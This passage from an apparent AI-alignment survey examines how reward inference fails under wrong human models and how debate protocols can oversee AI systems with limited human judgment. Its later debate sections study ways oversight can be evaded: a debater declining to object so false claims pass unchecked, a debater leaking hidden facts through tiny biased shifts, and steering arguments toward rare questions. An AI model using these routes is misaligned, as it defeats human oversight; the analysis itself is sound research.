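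Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be more complex than the three absurd pairs to show that simplicity favours the absurd ones. They offer this as a conjecture, and the evidence is informal. A sensible pair must specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair also depends on judgements about what counts as irrational, which differ between people. In studies of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choice under risk, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The conjecture seems likely to be true, but nobody can prove it without a definition of "sensible", and a good definition would already solve most of the problem.

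Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the absurd pairs near the minimum. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs above, but a pair that follows one of them in some states and another in the rest can still meet the requirement.

### What has to be assumed instead

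People infer each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They hope that, given a few such assumptions, everything else could be determined from data.

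The 73% example partly supports this hope. Assuming that β is positive is enough to conclude that the lawyer prefers A, and assuming that β is 1 determines the difference in value. The first assumption is modest, but none of her choices could confirm it, and it is false of the lawyer who is drawn to familiar wording. Asking her which draft she prefers doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is another action that a planner has to explain. Assuming that people usually mean what they say is reasonable, but it is also a normative assumption.

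Such assumptions might come from the process that produces the behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to lose to Bob to flatter him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, reading her code could reveal which goal she has, provided a variable named something like "probability of winning" really stands for that. For a human Alice, someone would have to find out what the corresponding activity in her brain stands for.

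Another source is behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such tasks to learn how to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a model of the person. In the contract example, lawyers could review drafts with planted faults, and the system could learn that familiar wording misleads them. This method doesn't need a formula for the lawyers' behaviour, but it assumes that the labels are right and that lawyers make the same kinds of mistakes on other contracts. Designers can test the second assumption on held-back labelled tasks, but not on contracts whose faults people can't find, where they would most want the system's help.

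Normative assumptions matter even more when the machine can influence the person. An advertiser's program may show someone a manipulative advertisement, record her purchase and infer that she likes the product. Armstrong and Mindermann show that her behaviour also fits the explanation that the advertisement overrode her preferences without changing them. Knowing the right explanation would not remove the danger of manipulation, because if she is less than perfectly rational, a machine that maximises her true reward does better by turning her into a perfect maximiser of it than by leaving her alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the "darker side" of Milli and colleagues' argument that the best machine sometimes disobeys an irrational person.

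### Which wrong models still give the right answer

Since some model is unavoidable, the next question is how accurate it has to be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives a general definition of robustness to an inaccurate model. Let g be the rule that actually turns the person's reward function R* into behaviour, and let f be the rule that the algorithm assumes. With unlimited data, the algorithm settles on a reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). The model f is *robust to misspecification with* g if R_H is always equivalent to R*. The weaker of the paper's two standards of equivalence requires R_H and R* to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

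They apply this to the three most common models in IRL. The first assumes that people act optimally. The second is the Boltzmann model, applied to the value of taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. The third, *maximal causal entropy*, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates under the stricter test. A wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The maximal causal entropy model likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on its entropy bonus.

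The Boltzmann model can be wrong in many more ways under the weaker standard. It gives the right optimal policies whenever the person takes every action with positive probability and takes the best actions most often. Suppose the lawyer compares drafts of a price clause with β = 3 and drafts of a liability clause with β = 1, because she finds liability harder. The better price draft is worth 1 more to her than the alternative, and the better liability draft is worth 2 more. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 for both infers differences of 3 and 2. It still picks the better draft of each clause. But if the other side will concede only one, the algorithm chooses the better price clause, although the better liability clause would gain her twice as much.

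The weaker standard is also less useful than it looks. If the person's most frequent action is always the best one, a machine could copy that action and do equally well in the same environment without inferring any rewards. Inferring rewards should help when the environment changes, but Skalse and Abate show that none of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies after a change in the discount rate or in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the model describes the person perfectly.

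The optimality model tolerates no errors. It assumes that every action the person ever chooses is one of the best available, so if the lawyer picks draft B once in twenty comparisons, it treats A and B as equally good. The proof is that the algorithm infers the set of optimal policies directly from her behaviour, so if she deviates from the model for some reward function, the algorithm infers the wrong set. Even when the model is right, it doesn't determine the ranking of the other policies, because if she always picks A, her choices don't show whether A is slightly or vastly better.

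### Discount rates and dynamics

All three models also need the person's discount factor, γ. Suppose the lawyer can wait a year for a fee of 1,000 or accept a settlement today. Her γ is 0.90, so the fee is worth 900 to her now. With β = 1, she chooses the settlement 73% of the time, which means it is worth 901 to her. A machine that assumes γ = 0.91 values the delayed fee at 910 and so infers the settlement is worth 911. It would then turn down an offer of 905 today in place of the settlement, although she would rather have the 905.

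An error of 0.01 has this effect because the two options nearly cancel out at her own discount rate. Skalse and Abate's proof makes such cancellations as large as necessary. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is called *potential shaping*. Over any sequence of events, the added terms cancel except for the one from the starting state, which is the same for every policy. R and R′ therefore rank all policies alike, and under each of the three models, a person who wants R behaves like one who wants R′. If the machine assumes a different rate γ̂, a remainder of (γ − γ̂) · Φ(s′) is left in every round, and it outweighs everything in R if Φ is large enough. The machine has to give the same answer for both people, but at its assumed rate their rewards can favour different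 policies, in which case it is wrong about at least one of them. Judging the answer at the person's true rate doesn't help, because the machine can't distinguish between two reward functions that are equivalent at its assumed rate but not at the true one.

Errors about the *dynamics*, the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes, do similar damage. Suppose the other side accepts a proposed clause half the time. A reward of 1,000 for acceptance and −1,000 for refusal then averages 0, so the lawyer behaves as if neither outcome mattered. A machine that puts the chance of acceptance at 51% calculates an average of 20. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to agents whose picture of the world is itself unknown. Its aim is to bound which actions an AI system might take in new situations, given all the pictures that fit its past behaviour,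 rather than to identify the one it has.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a slightly wrong discount rate can make the inferred reward function very inaccurate. In 2023 they had expected a nearly correct rate to give nearly correct results. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order, 1 means the opposite order, and about 0.5 means that they are unrelated. In any environment where actions make a difference, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed if the discount rate is wrong, however small the error. The same holds for wrong dynamics. Almost any two reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so in the worst case the inferred reward is no better than one picked at random.

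They also consider small errors in the observed behaviour. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small error can lead to a reward function that ranks policies in nearly the opposite order to the true one. A lawyer who picks A 50.1% of the time is almost impossible to tell apart from one who picks it 49.9% of the time, but under the model they have opposite preferences. This way of comparing reward functions ignores how strong the preferences are. Confusing the two lawyers does little harm if both are nearly indifferent. It could do a lot of harm if they care about the difference but choose carelessly, and the percentages don't show which is the case.

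These are worst-case results over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate note that some might no longer hold if the designer allows only certain reward functions, such as ones that depend on a few features of the world. That restriction adds another assumption about what the person wants, because the true reward function has to be among those allowed.

For the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models, their 2024 paper also gives an exact condition for robustness. Inference is robust to a person's departures from the model only if she always behaves as the model predicts for some reward function close to her true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a positive result under a condition of this kind. A learner observes an expert under a range of dynamics and infers a reward. That reward carries over to new dynamics as well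 as the expert's own slightly mistaken reward would, up to an error that shrinks with more data. A wrong β is again harmless, as long as the rescaled reward stays within a fixed size limit. The condition covers a lawyer who slightly overvalues plain wording, but not one whose choices fit only a reward function far from her true one. The condition is also close to the theorem's conclusion, because it assumes that the person's behaviour points to nearly the right reward.

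### When small errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study a narrower problem and reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their reward function has a known form with a few unknown parameters θ, which the algorithm estimates by maximum likelihood under the assumed human model. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

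Their first result is negative. For any assumed model, any set of observations and any limit on the divergence, however small, they construct a person who stays within the limit but for whom the algorithm's error is of the order of the whole range of θ. The construction needs actions on a continuous scale. Suppose the lawyer proposes a cap on liability between 0 and 1,000,000, and the data contain a single proposal of 987,654.32. The algorithm infers that she wants a high cap. But she may want a low one and follow the model exactly, except for a strong attraction to figures within a tiny fraction of a cent of 987,654.32. She almost never proposes a figure in so narrow an interval, so she hardly differs from the model. Yet the probability density is highest there, so 987,654.32 is technically her most likely proposal.

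This person is designed to fit data that the algorithm has already seen, and she would almost never produce those data. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the example unlikely in practice, which seems right. Their second result excludes it by averaging over the data that the person would produce. Let θ* be the true parameters, θ̃ the inferred ones and D the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions at θ*, averaged over the states she visits. They prove that

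the average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is at most (2/c) · D.

The error that grows linearly here is the squared distance, so halving D lowers the bound on the distance itself by only about 30%.

The result needs two assumptions. The true parameters must be the only ones that fit the person's behaviour best, and behaviour must be *strongly log-concave* in the parameters, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as θ changes, at a rate of at least c > 0. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues require this of both the person and the assumed model, but with unlimited data only the assumed model has to satisfy it. The algorithm then picks the θ̃ that fits the person's behaviour best, and θ* can fit worse by at most D. Because the curve bends at a rate of at least c, parameters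 that fit only slightly worse can't be far from θ̃.

Suppose the difference in value between the two drafts is 1, and the designer knows that it lies between −3 and 3. The model assumes β = 1, which gives c ≈ 0.045, and predicts that the lawyer picks A 73% of the time. If she picks it 65% of the time, D is about 0.016, and the squared error is at most about 0.7. The actual squared error is about 0.15, because the algorithm infers a difference of 0.62. But if familiar wording leads her to pick A only 20% of the time, D is about 0.61 and the bound is about 27. The squared error in this example cannot exceed 16 anyway, so the bound is uninformative. A designer can calculate c from the model, but measuring D requires knowing what the lawyer really wants.

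Hong and colleagues apply the bound to a person with the wrong discount rate and find that D is at most proportional to the error in γ, but the constant can be enormous. In a small world like the ones they test, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit on D is about 670, while the squared error in θ can't exceed 9. The theorem shows that the error in θ eventually shrinks as the error in γ does, but the bound is too loose to be useful when γ is off by 0.01.

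Their experiments gave much better results than this. In three grid worlds, a simulated person heads for a goal of unknown value or stops at a nearer one worth 1, and each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some of the simulated people underestimate this chance, and others are short-sighted. In a second task, the algorithm infers the position of a landing pad from how a simulated pilot steers a spacecraft. These pilots misjudge the craft's acceleration or are still learning to fly. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the person and the model.

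Ten people played the landing game to provide the human data. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings, then mixed it in increasing proportions into a near-optimal model of the pilot. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the share of human behaviour rose, which shows that a better model can help with biases that nobody designed. But they improved the model by mixing in the policy that generated the data, whereas a researcher trying to improve a model doesn't know which changes will make it more accurate. Each task also had only one unknown number, which leaves few ways for an inference to go wrong.

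### Whether the two groups disagree

The theorems are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward ranks policies correctly in the worst case, allowing any reward function. Hong and colleagues study the average error in estimates of a few parameters, assuming that every change in those parameters changes behaviour. Potential shaping changes the reward function without changing behaviour, so Hong and colleagues' assumptions exclude the cases that Skalse and Abate use to prove that a slightly wrong discount rate can make the inferred ranking badly wrong.

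The groups do disagree about what to expect in practice. Hong and colleagues conclude that better human models will give better rewards. Skalse and Abate see a serious challenge to using IRL to learn what people want. They criticise the assumptions behind the hopeful result in both their 2024 paper on sensitivity and a longer synthesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They object that more than one reward function usually fits a person's behaviour equally well, that log-concavity is a "rather opaque condition", and that parameters can be close together and still lead to opposite choices. For example, value differences of 0.01 and −0.01 between two drafts are close, but they lead to opposite recommendations.

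Hong and colleagues concede part of this. They describe a simple navigation task in which moving up is best when θ is low or high but not in between, which violates log-concavity. They also warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could make catastrophically bad inferences without noticing. Their result is most credible where the designer knows the form of the reward and lacks only a few numbers, such as the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate's results are more relevant to a system that has to learn what someone values in general, because nobody can list the possible reward functions in advance or be sure the list includes the true one.

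## Debate proofs that hold for any human oracle

The theorems about debate show only that a protocol that asks a human H fewer questions returns M(H), the result of the full procedure with all its questions to H. The proofs need no assumption about why H answers as she does, because they don't use her answers to infer anything else about her. Inverse reinforcement learning does need such an assumption, because it infers a person's hidden reward function from their behaviour.

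### Games of alternating moves

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a person. Each system sees a question and states an answer, then the two take turns making short statements. The person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one system's gain is the other's loss. To study the game mathematically, the paper replaces the person with H, which can be any polynomial-time algorithm. The number of steps such an algorithm takes is at most a fixed power of the length of its input.

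Suppose a client wants to know whether any wording of a liability clause can withstand every objection. Debater A proposes a wording x, debater B raises an objection y, and H(x, y) is 1 if the lawyer still finds the wording acceptable. If both play as well as possible, A wins exactly when

∃x ∀y H(x, y) = 1,

or in words, when there is a wording x that she accepts whatever objection y B raises. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. With ten turns and twenty options at each, the game can end in about ten trillion ways, but the lawyer judges only the one ending that the debaters reach.

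*PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. Games like this one are in PSPACE because a computer can check the possible lines of play one at a time, remembering only the current one. Irving and colleagues proved the converse, that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

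Their example of counting primes shows how the proof works. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose A claims there are 78,500. A must then say how many lie below 500,000 and how many above, and the two counts must add up to 78,500. At least one of these counts is false, and B points to it. A splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If A's first count is right, A can split it correctly every time, so B never has a false count to point to.

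The same halving works for any computation with limited memory. A computation with S bits of memory has at most 2^S states, so it either stops within 2^S steps or repeats itself forever. A claims that the computation reaches "yes" and names its state halfway through. B says which half A is lying about, and they repeat this on that half. After about S rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. With 100 bits of memory, about 100 rounds settle a dispute over 10^30 steps.

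Now suppose A claims that the lawyer would reject none of the contract's 400 clauses. The debaters repeatedly halve the contract, as they did the numbers, and after nine rounds they disagree about one clause, which the judge shows to the lawyer. The argument used no facts about prime numbers, so it also works for a property that only the lawyer can judge. In the general proof, if the disputed step is a question to H, the judge asks H. A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle. The debate result, usually written DEBATE = PSPACE, relativises, so it holds for every human whose answers a function can represent.

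The theorem lets the designer choose the judge's procedure. In the counting game, the judge has to check that the numbers add up and ignore everything else the debaters say. The theorem doesn't apply to a person who instead picks the more persuasive speaker. This is why the judge in later theorems is a short program.

### Why one prover is not enough

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any PSPACE question. This theorem is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. Using only one AI system would be convenient because there would be no opponent to train, but there would also be no opponent to point out where the lie is, so the proof relies on algebra to find it.

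A contract with four clauses can illustrate the idea. The clauses are labeled (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and f(x, y) is 1 if clause (x, y) is bad and 0 otherwise. If only the last clause is bad, then f(x, y) = xy. Any logical formula can be turned into a polynomial in this way, by replacing "x and y" with xy and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The verifier does all arithmetic modulo a prime such as 101, so the only numbers are 0 to 100, which form a *finite field*.

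The prover claims a total number of bad clauses and sends a polynomial g(x) that should equal f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total, so a prover who lies about the total must also lie about g. The true g and the false one are different straight lines, which agree in at most one point. The verifier picks x at random, say 37, and the prover must now defend its value for g(37), which is almost certainly wrong if the prover lied. They do the same for y. If the verifier picks 58, it then only has to check the prover's claim about f(37, 58), whose true value is 37 · 58 = 2146, or 25 modulo 101.

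A verifier that has the formula for f can do this multiplication. If f is the lawyer's opinion, there is no clause (37, 58) to show her. The verifier could calculate the missing value from her answers about all four real clauses, but with a contract of 400 clauses it would have to ask her about all 400, so the protocol would save her no work. The problem extends beyond this proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false once computations can consult a black box, and so is the PCP theorem, which lets a verifier check a suitably encoded proof by reading three random bits of it.

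Irving and Simon Marshall, of the UK AI Security Institute, turned this into a rule of thumb in a 2025 post, *The need to relativise in debate*. The rule is that an interactive-proof result must relativise to matter for AI safety, because we can ask people questions but can't write them down as circuits or extend them to a finite field. It applies only where something like a human does the checking. Irving and Marshall don't define exactly what counts as a non-relativising result, and they would welcome an application that broke the rule, since techniques that don't relativise are often stronger. A result can also relativise and still be useless. Giving everybody the same oracle represents human intuition and its limits, but it leaves out the limits of the machines' own intuition.

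Chen and colleagues have since found that one prover is enough for some oracles. If the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs to query it only once, although the protocol is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time. A standard construction extends a database to such a polynomial, so the result is promising for checking claims against stored records. However, the lawyer still has no way to answer a question about clause (37, 58).

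### Debaters with limited time

In the example with 100 bits of memory, an honest A has to know the state of the computation after 2^99 steps. No AI system could work that out, so DEBATE = PSPACE describes debaters that can't exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *doubly-efficient* debate instead starts from a procedure M with a manageable number of steps T. The honest debater needs little more time than running M takes, the verifier needs far less, and the guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that, in exchange, the method solves a more limited class of problems.

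The simplest protocol assumes that H always gives the same answer to the same question. A writes out a complete record of M's computation, including a prediction of H's answer to every question. B names one entry that it claims doesn't follow from the earlier entries it depends on. The verifier looks up those entries and checks the one B named, which takes at most one question to H. In the contract example, the record consists of 400 predicted answers and a verdict. If A predicts that the lawyer will pass every clause but she would reject clause 212, B names clause 212 and she reads it. If the record is correct, any entry B names passes the check. The honest debater therefore always wins, and the amount of human judgment needed stays the same however long the contract is.

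The record must be one that people could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let A propose the solution and argue for it, but the argument must meet the same requirement. They leave open what to do about AI systems whose conclusions come from computations with no human-checkable record of reasonable length.

### A human who answers differently each time

Real people don't always give the same answer, so the main theorem lets H answer each question at random with some fixed probability of "yes". The record of M is then also random, and A can't simply write it out, since a dishonest A would pick a lucky record. The two debaters build it together instead, one bit at a time:

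1. A claims a probability p̂ that the next bit is 1. If the next bit is H's answer to a question, p̂ is a claim about how often H says yes to it.
2. A and B together produce a random number z between 0 and 1.
3. The next bit is 1 if z is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
4. B can abort, which ends the debate and puts A's latest claim to the test.

If B never aborts, the last bit of the record is the verdict.

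Neither side must be able to rig the random number. Each side contributes a number, and z is their sum without its whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. If one of the two numbers is uniformly random and independent of the other, z is uniformly random too. But a debater who knew that the other had chosen 0.71 could choose 0.29 and make z zero, which turns the next bit into a 1 whatever p̂ is. The protocol prevents this by *cross-examination*, in which the contributions come from separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate with each other. This is easy to arrange with language models, because one can run the same model again with the earlier messages removed from its context. The technique comes from earlier work by Barnes and Christiano, who showed that it greatly extends what debaters with unlimited computing power can prove.

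When B aborts, the verifier collects r independent answers to the disputed question and compares the share of yeses with p̂. A loses if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, where d is a number that depends on M. If the disputed bit is an ordinary step of M rather than an answer from H, the verifier just carries out the step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions say to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. A leaves one out and claims that a human would see such a flaw in it with probability 3/4. B aborts, human raters look at only this study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

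Independent answers are easier to get from a pool of raters than from one person, who would presumably remember her previous answers. With a pool, H is best understood as a rater picked at random, and M(H) as what the procedure would return if every question went to a new rater.

### The Lipschitz condition

A can also lie by a tiny amount at every step. Suppose the lawyer passes each of the 400 clauses with probability 0.999, so M approves the contract with probability 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.67. If A claims a probability of 1 each time, the contract always passes, even though each claim is off by only 0.001. B could abort at any step, but the verifier would need a very large number of answers to confirm an error that small.

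The theorem therefore requires that small changes in the answers have a limited effect on the verdict. M is *K-Lipschitz* at H if, for every input x and every other oracle H′,

|P(M(H) = 1) − P(M(H′) = 1)| < K · δ,

where δ is the largest difference between H and H′ in the probability of a yes to any one question. With K = 5, answer probabilities that shift by at most 0.02 move the probability of the final verdict by at most 0.1. A procedure that asks five questions and approves if all the answers are yes meets this bound. If each yes has probability 0.92, it approves with probability 0.66. Raising 0.92 to 0.94 raises this to 0.73, a change of about 0.07.

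The proof treats A's small lies as a description of a slightly different human. Either some claim is so far off that B aborts and almost certainly wins, or all of A's claims fit an oracle H′ whose probabilities are within 1/d of H's. In the second case, the debate runs M on H′ instead of H, and the condition ensures that this changes M's probability of saying yes by at most K/d. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, rounded up, so the change is at most 1/150. They assume that M says yes with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes and below 1/3 when it is no. With the other sources of error included, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5 when the answer is yes, and a dishonest A wins with probability at most 2/5 when it is no. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of error to about 1%.

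The Lipschitz condition restricts the procedure M, not the person. A procedure that asks at most five questions satisfies it with K = 5 for every possible human, and a designer can establish this by reading the instructions, without studying the people who will answer. Strictly speaking, the condition is defined for M at one particular human H, so K may be smaller for some people than for others, but a designer who doesn't know the person can use the largest value.

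For the contract procedure, in which every clause has to pass, the largest value is 400. If M instead has three lawyers read each clause and takes the majority answer, K = 30 is enough for every possible H, because one stray answer no longer decides the result on its own. The designer changes the instructions without assuming anything new about the lawyers, since the oracle model already treats their answers as independent.

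The number of human answers grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort only if K is small compared with the square root of T. The constants are also large. The verifier takes r = 192d² · ln 100 answers to the disputed question, which is about 20 million for K = 1 and about 500 million for K = 5. With that much effort, a lawyer could read the whole contract many times. Other versions of the proof, including the Lean version in *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, have different constants, but measuring a probability to within 1/(4d) always takes a number of answers proportional to d². The theorem shows that the amount of human judgment needn't grow with the length of the task, but not that people could supply that amount for any task they have in mind today.

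The tolerance also gives the debaters some freedom that the theorem doesn't control. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that shifts every claim slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the verdict. If the shift Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest opponent almost never has grounds to abort, and the verdict hardly changes. But the amount of information in the record about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the record reveals the fact. They compare this to a debate on whether a bridge is unsafe, in which one side proves its point entirely with evidence that suggests poor maintenance.

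Their partial remedy lets B also object to the average error over the last W claims. An error that always points the same way then becomes detectable once it exceeds roughly 1/(d√W), but the verifier has to do more work. For small K and records of ordinary length, the leak through rounding is tiny. With K = 1, Δ²T doesn't reach 1 until T is nearly 6 million. Choosing between several true arguments, as in the bridge example, seems a much more practical way to influence a reader. The oracle model leaves out such influence, so the theorems don't cover a lawyer whose later judgments change because of what she read in a debate.

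### How much of the debate the judge has to read

Questions to H are one cost of a debate, and reading the transcript is another. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits that a verifier has to read to decide f correctly. The bits can come from the input or from anything the debaters wrote. Their main theorem is

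PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)},

where n is the length of the input in bits. The class on the left is PSPACE with some help, in the form of a piece of advice of polynomial length that is the same for all inputs of length n. Everything that an efficient debate can decide, it can therefore decide with a verifier who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, and nothing outside the class has this property.

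The upper bound again comes from cross-examination. Suppose a circuit with s logic gates computes f. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier reads the log₂ s bits of Bob's message and three more bits, the gate's output and its two inputs, so DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3. For harder problems in PSPACE, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. The verifier of that debate runs a circuit of polynomial size, and Alice and Bob then argue about this circuit in the same way, so the debaters do most of the verifier's work.

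The lower bound follows from a counting argument. If a verifier reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions it could ever read. If f depends on every bit of its input, those positions must include all n, so ℓ is at least log₂ n. Letting the verifier choose at random and err a third of the time lowers this bound by at most about three bits. Much better lower bounds are unlikely to appear soon, because a proof that some function in NP needs log₂ n + 6 bits would show that it needs circuits with at least 8n gates, and the best such circuit lower bound so far is about 5n.

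Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude in the 2026 paper that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. This is a little optimistic, since 20 is the lower bound. Their upper bound is 27 bits for a circuit of ten million gates and 43 for one of a trillion, though a person could read even 43 bits in seconds.

These are bits of text, however, and most of them require no judgment. In the contract example, the input has 400 bits, one for each clause, and a bit is 1 if the lawyer would pass the clause. Bob needs nine bits to name a clause, and the verifier then reads one bit of the input. All ten queries count equally toward DQC, but nine only give the clause number, while the tenth requires a lawyer to read the clause and think about it. The open problems that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list in the 2026 paper include how questions about human values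 would change the count. They also include whether the bound still holds when the debaters have limited computing power, since the paper's proofs assume it is unlimited.

### What the debaters have to be like

None of these proofs relies on a model of the human, but they all require the debaters to play well. In the wording example, the guarantee that A wins exactly when a good wording exists depends on A finding such a wording if there is one, and on B finding the best objection. If B overlooks an objection that would have changed the lawyer's mind, A wins with a bad clause. Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

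Doubly-efficient debate proves part of that claim. The debater on the correct side has a polynomial-time strategy that wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent, so the correct side wins more often if both systems play the zero-sum game optimally. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models with the right incentives and the same abilities, one of which is truthful. The objection about abilities is weaker here, because the honest debater can be much weaker than its opponent. It must still be able to carry out all of M, and even then, arguments whose flaws take too much computation to find remain a problem.

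The objection about incentives applies fully, because the existence of a winning strategy doesn't mean that training will find it. Irving and colleagues only hope that self-play will come close to an equilibrium in which both sides tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Standard algorithms for learning to play repeated games are impractical here because they need time polynomial in the number of possible moves, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 statements of 100 words. Xinyi Chen, Angelica Chen and colleagues (2023) give an algorithm whose regret, the shortfall compared with better play in hindsight, grows only with the logarithm of that number. But the algorithm needs its own oracle, which represents access to AI systems, so the guarantee depends on how good those systems already are.

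The game also has to be zero-sum in what the debaters themselves want, not just in the scores the designer gives them. If both systems want something other than winning, B can let a false claim pass. In the protocol for a human who answers at random, B can do this by never aborting, and the verifier then returns the last bit of the record without asking the human anything. In the halving games, and when A writes out the whole record, B has to point to a half or an entry, but it can choose a correct one, and the judge's check then finds no error. The guarantees don't cover this case, since neither debater is playing the honest strategy. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues plan to trust A's output as long as B doesn't object, with no human involved, so the reliability of the output at that stage depends entirely on B's willingness to object.

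The debaters need to know the human well enough to predict her answers. In the proof for K = 1, an honest A estimates the probability of each answer to within 1/1200. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may attribute too much power to AI systems, and they ask whether an approximately correct copy of H would be enough. Suppose both debaters expect the lawyer to pass clause 212, but she would reject it. B then sees nothing to challenge, and the protocol approves a contract that M(H) would have rejected.

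So debate still needs an accurate model of the human, but the debaters have to learn it, and it doesn't have to be stated in the theorem. The advantage is that a designer can test the model by asking the lawyer randomly chosen questions and comparing her answers with the predictions, which is impossible for a claim about her hidden preferences. But a random sample gives little evidence about rare questions, and a dishonest debater has an incentive to steer the argument towards those.

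## Proofs that allow the human some wrong answers

The debate theorems guarantee only M(H), so M's questions have to expose the lawyer's fixed misreadings. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, calls this "a lot to ask of M". He proposes assuming that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, without anyone having to know which ones. This assumption is weaker than "the human is right" but still strong enough to be useful.

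### A cap on errors over a distribution of questions

Irving starts with a procedure N that would be safe if H made no errors, but is unsafe with the real H. He then assumes that

H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions x drawn from μ,

where μ is a probability distribution over questions. If μ is uniform over 10,000 stored clauses and ε is 1%, the lawyer may misread up to 100 of them. She may misread the same clause every time, and her errors may all favour the same side.

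In Irving's debate, Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob also chooses a set R of questions whose total probability under μ is at most ε. Whenever the human answers a question from R, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

Let E be the set of questions that H gets wrong. By assumption, E has probability at most ε, so Bob can choose R = E and correct every error. A false claim then loses, as it would if H were always right. But Bob can also choose any other set of this size and falsify correct answers, so a true claim wins only if Alice has an argument that survives every such change. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. Bob's changes add to the lawyer's own errors, so a true claim is sure to win with every lawyer who meets the cap only if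 its argument survives changes to a fraction 2ε of the right answers.

Bob needs to know where the human's errors are, although the designer doesn't. Irving expects that debaters with limited computing power could account only for sets of questions that have an efficient description. With this limit, Bob could reject the human's answers about every clause that contains an exception to an exception, but not about a scattered set of clauses with nothing in common.

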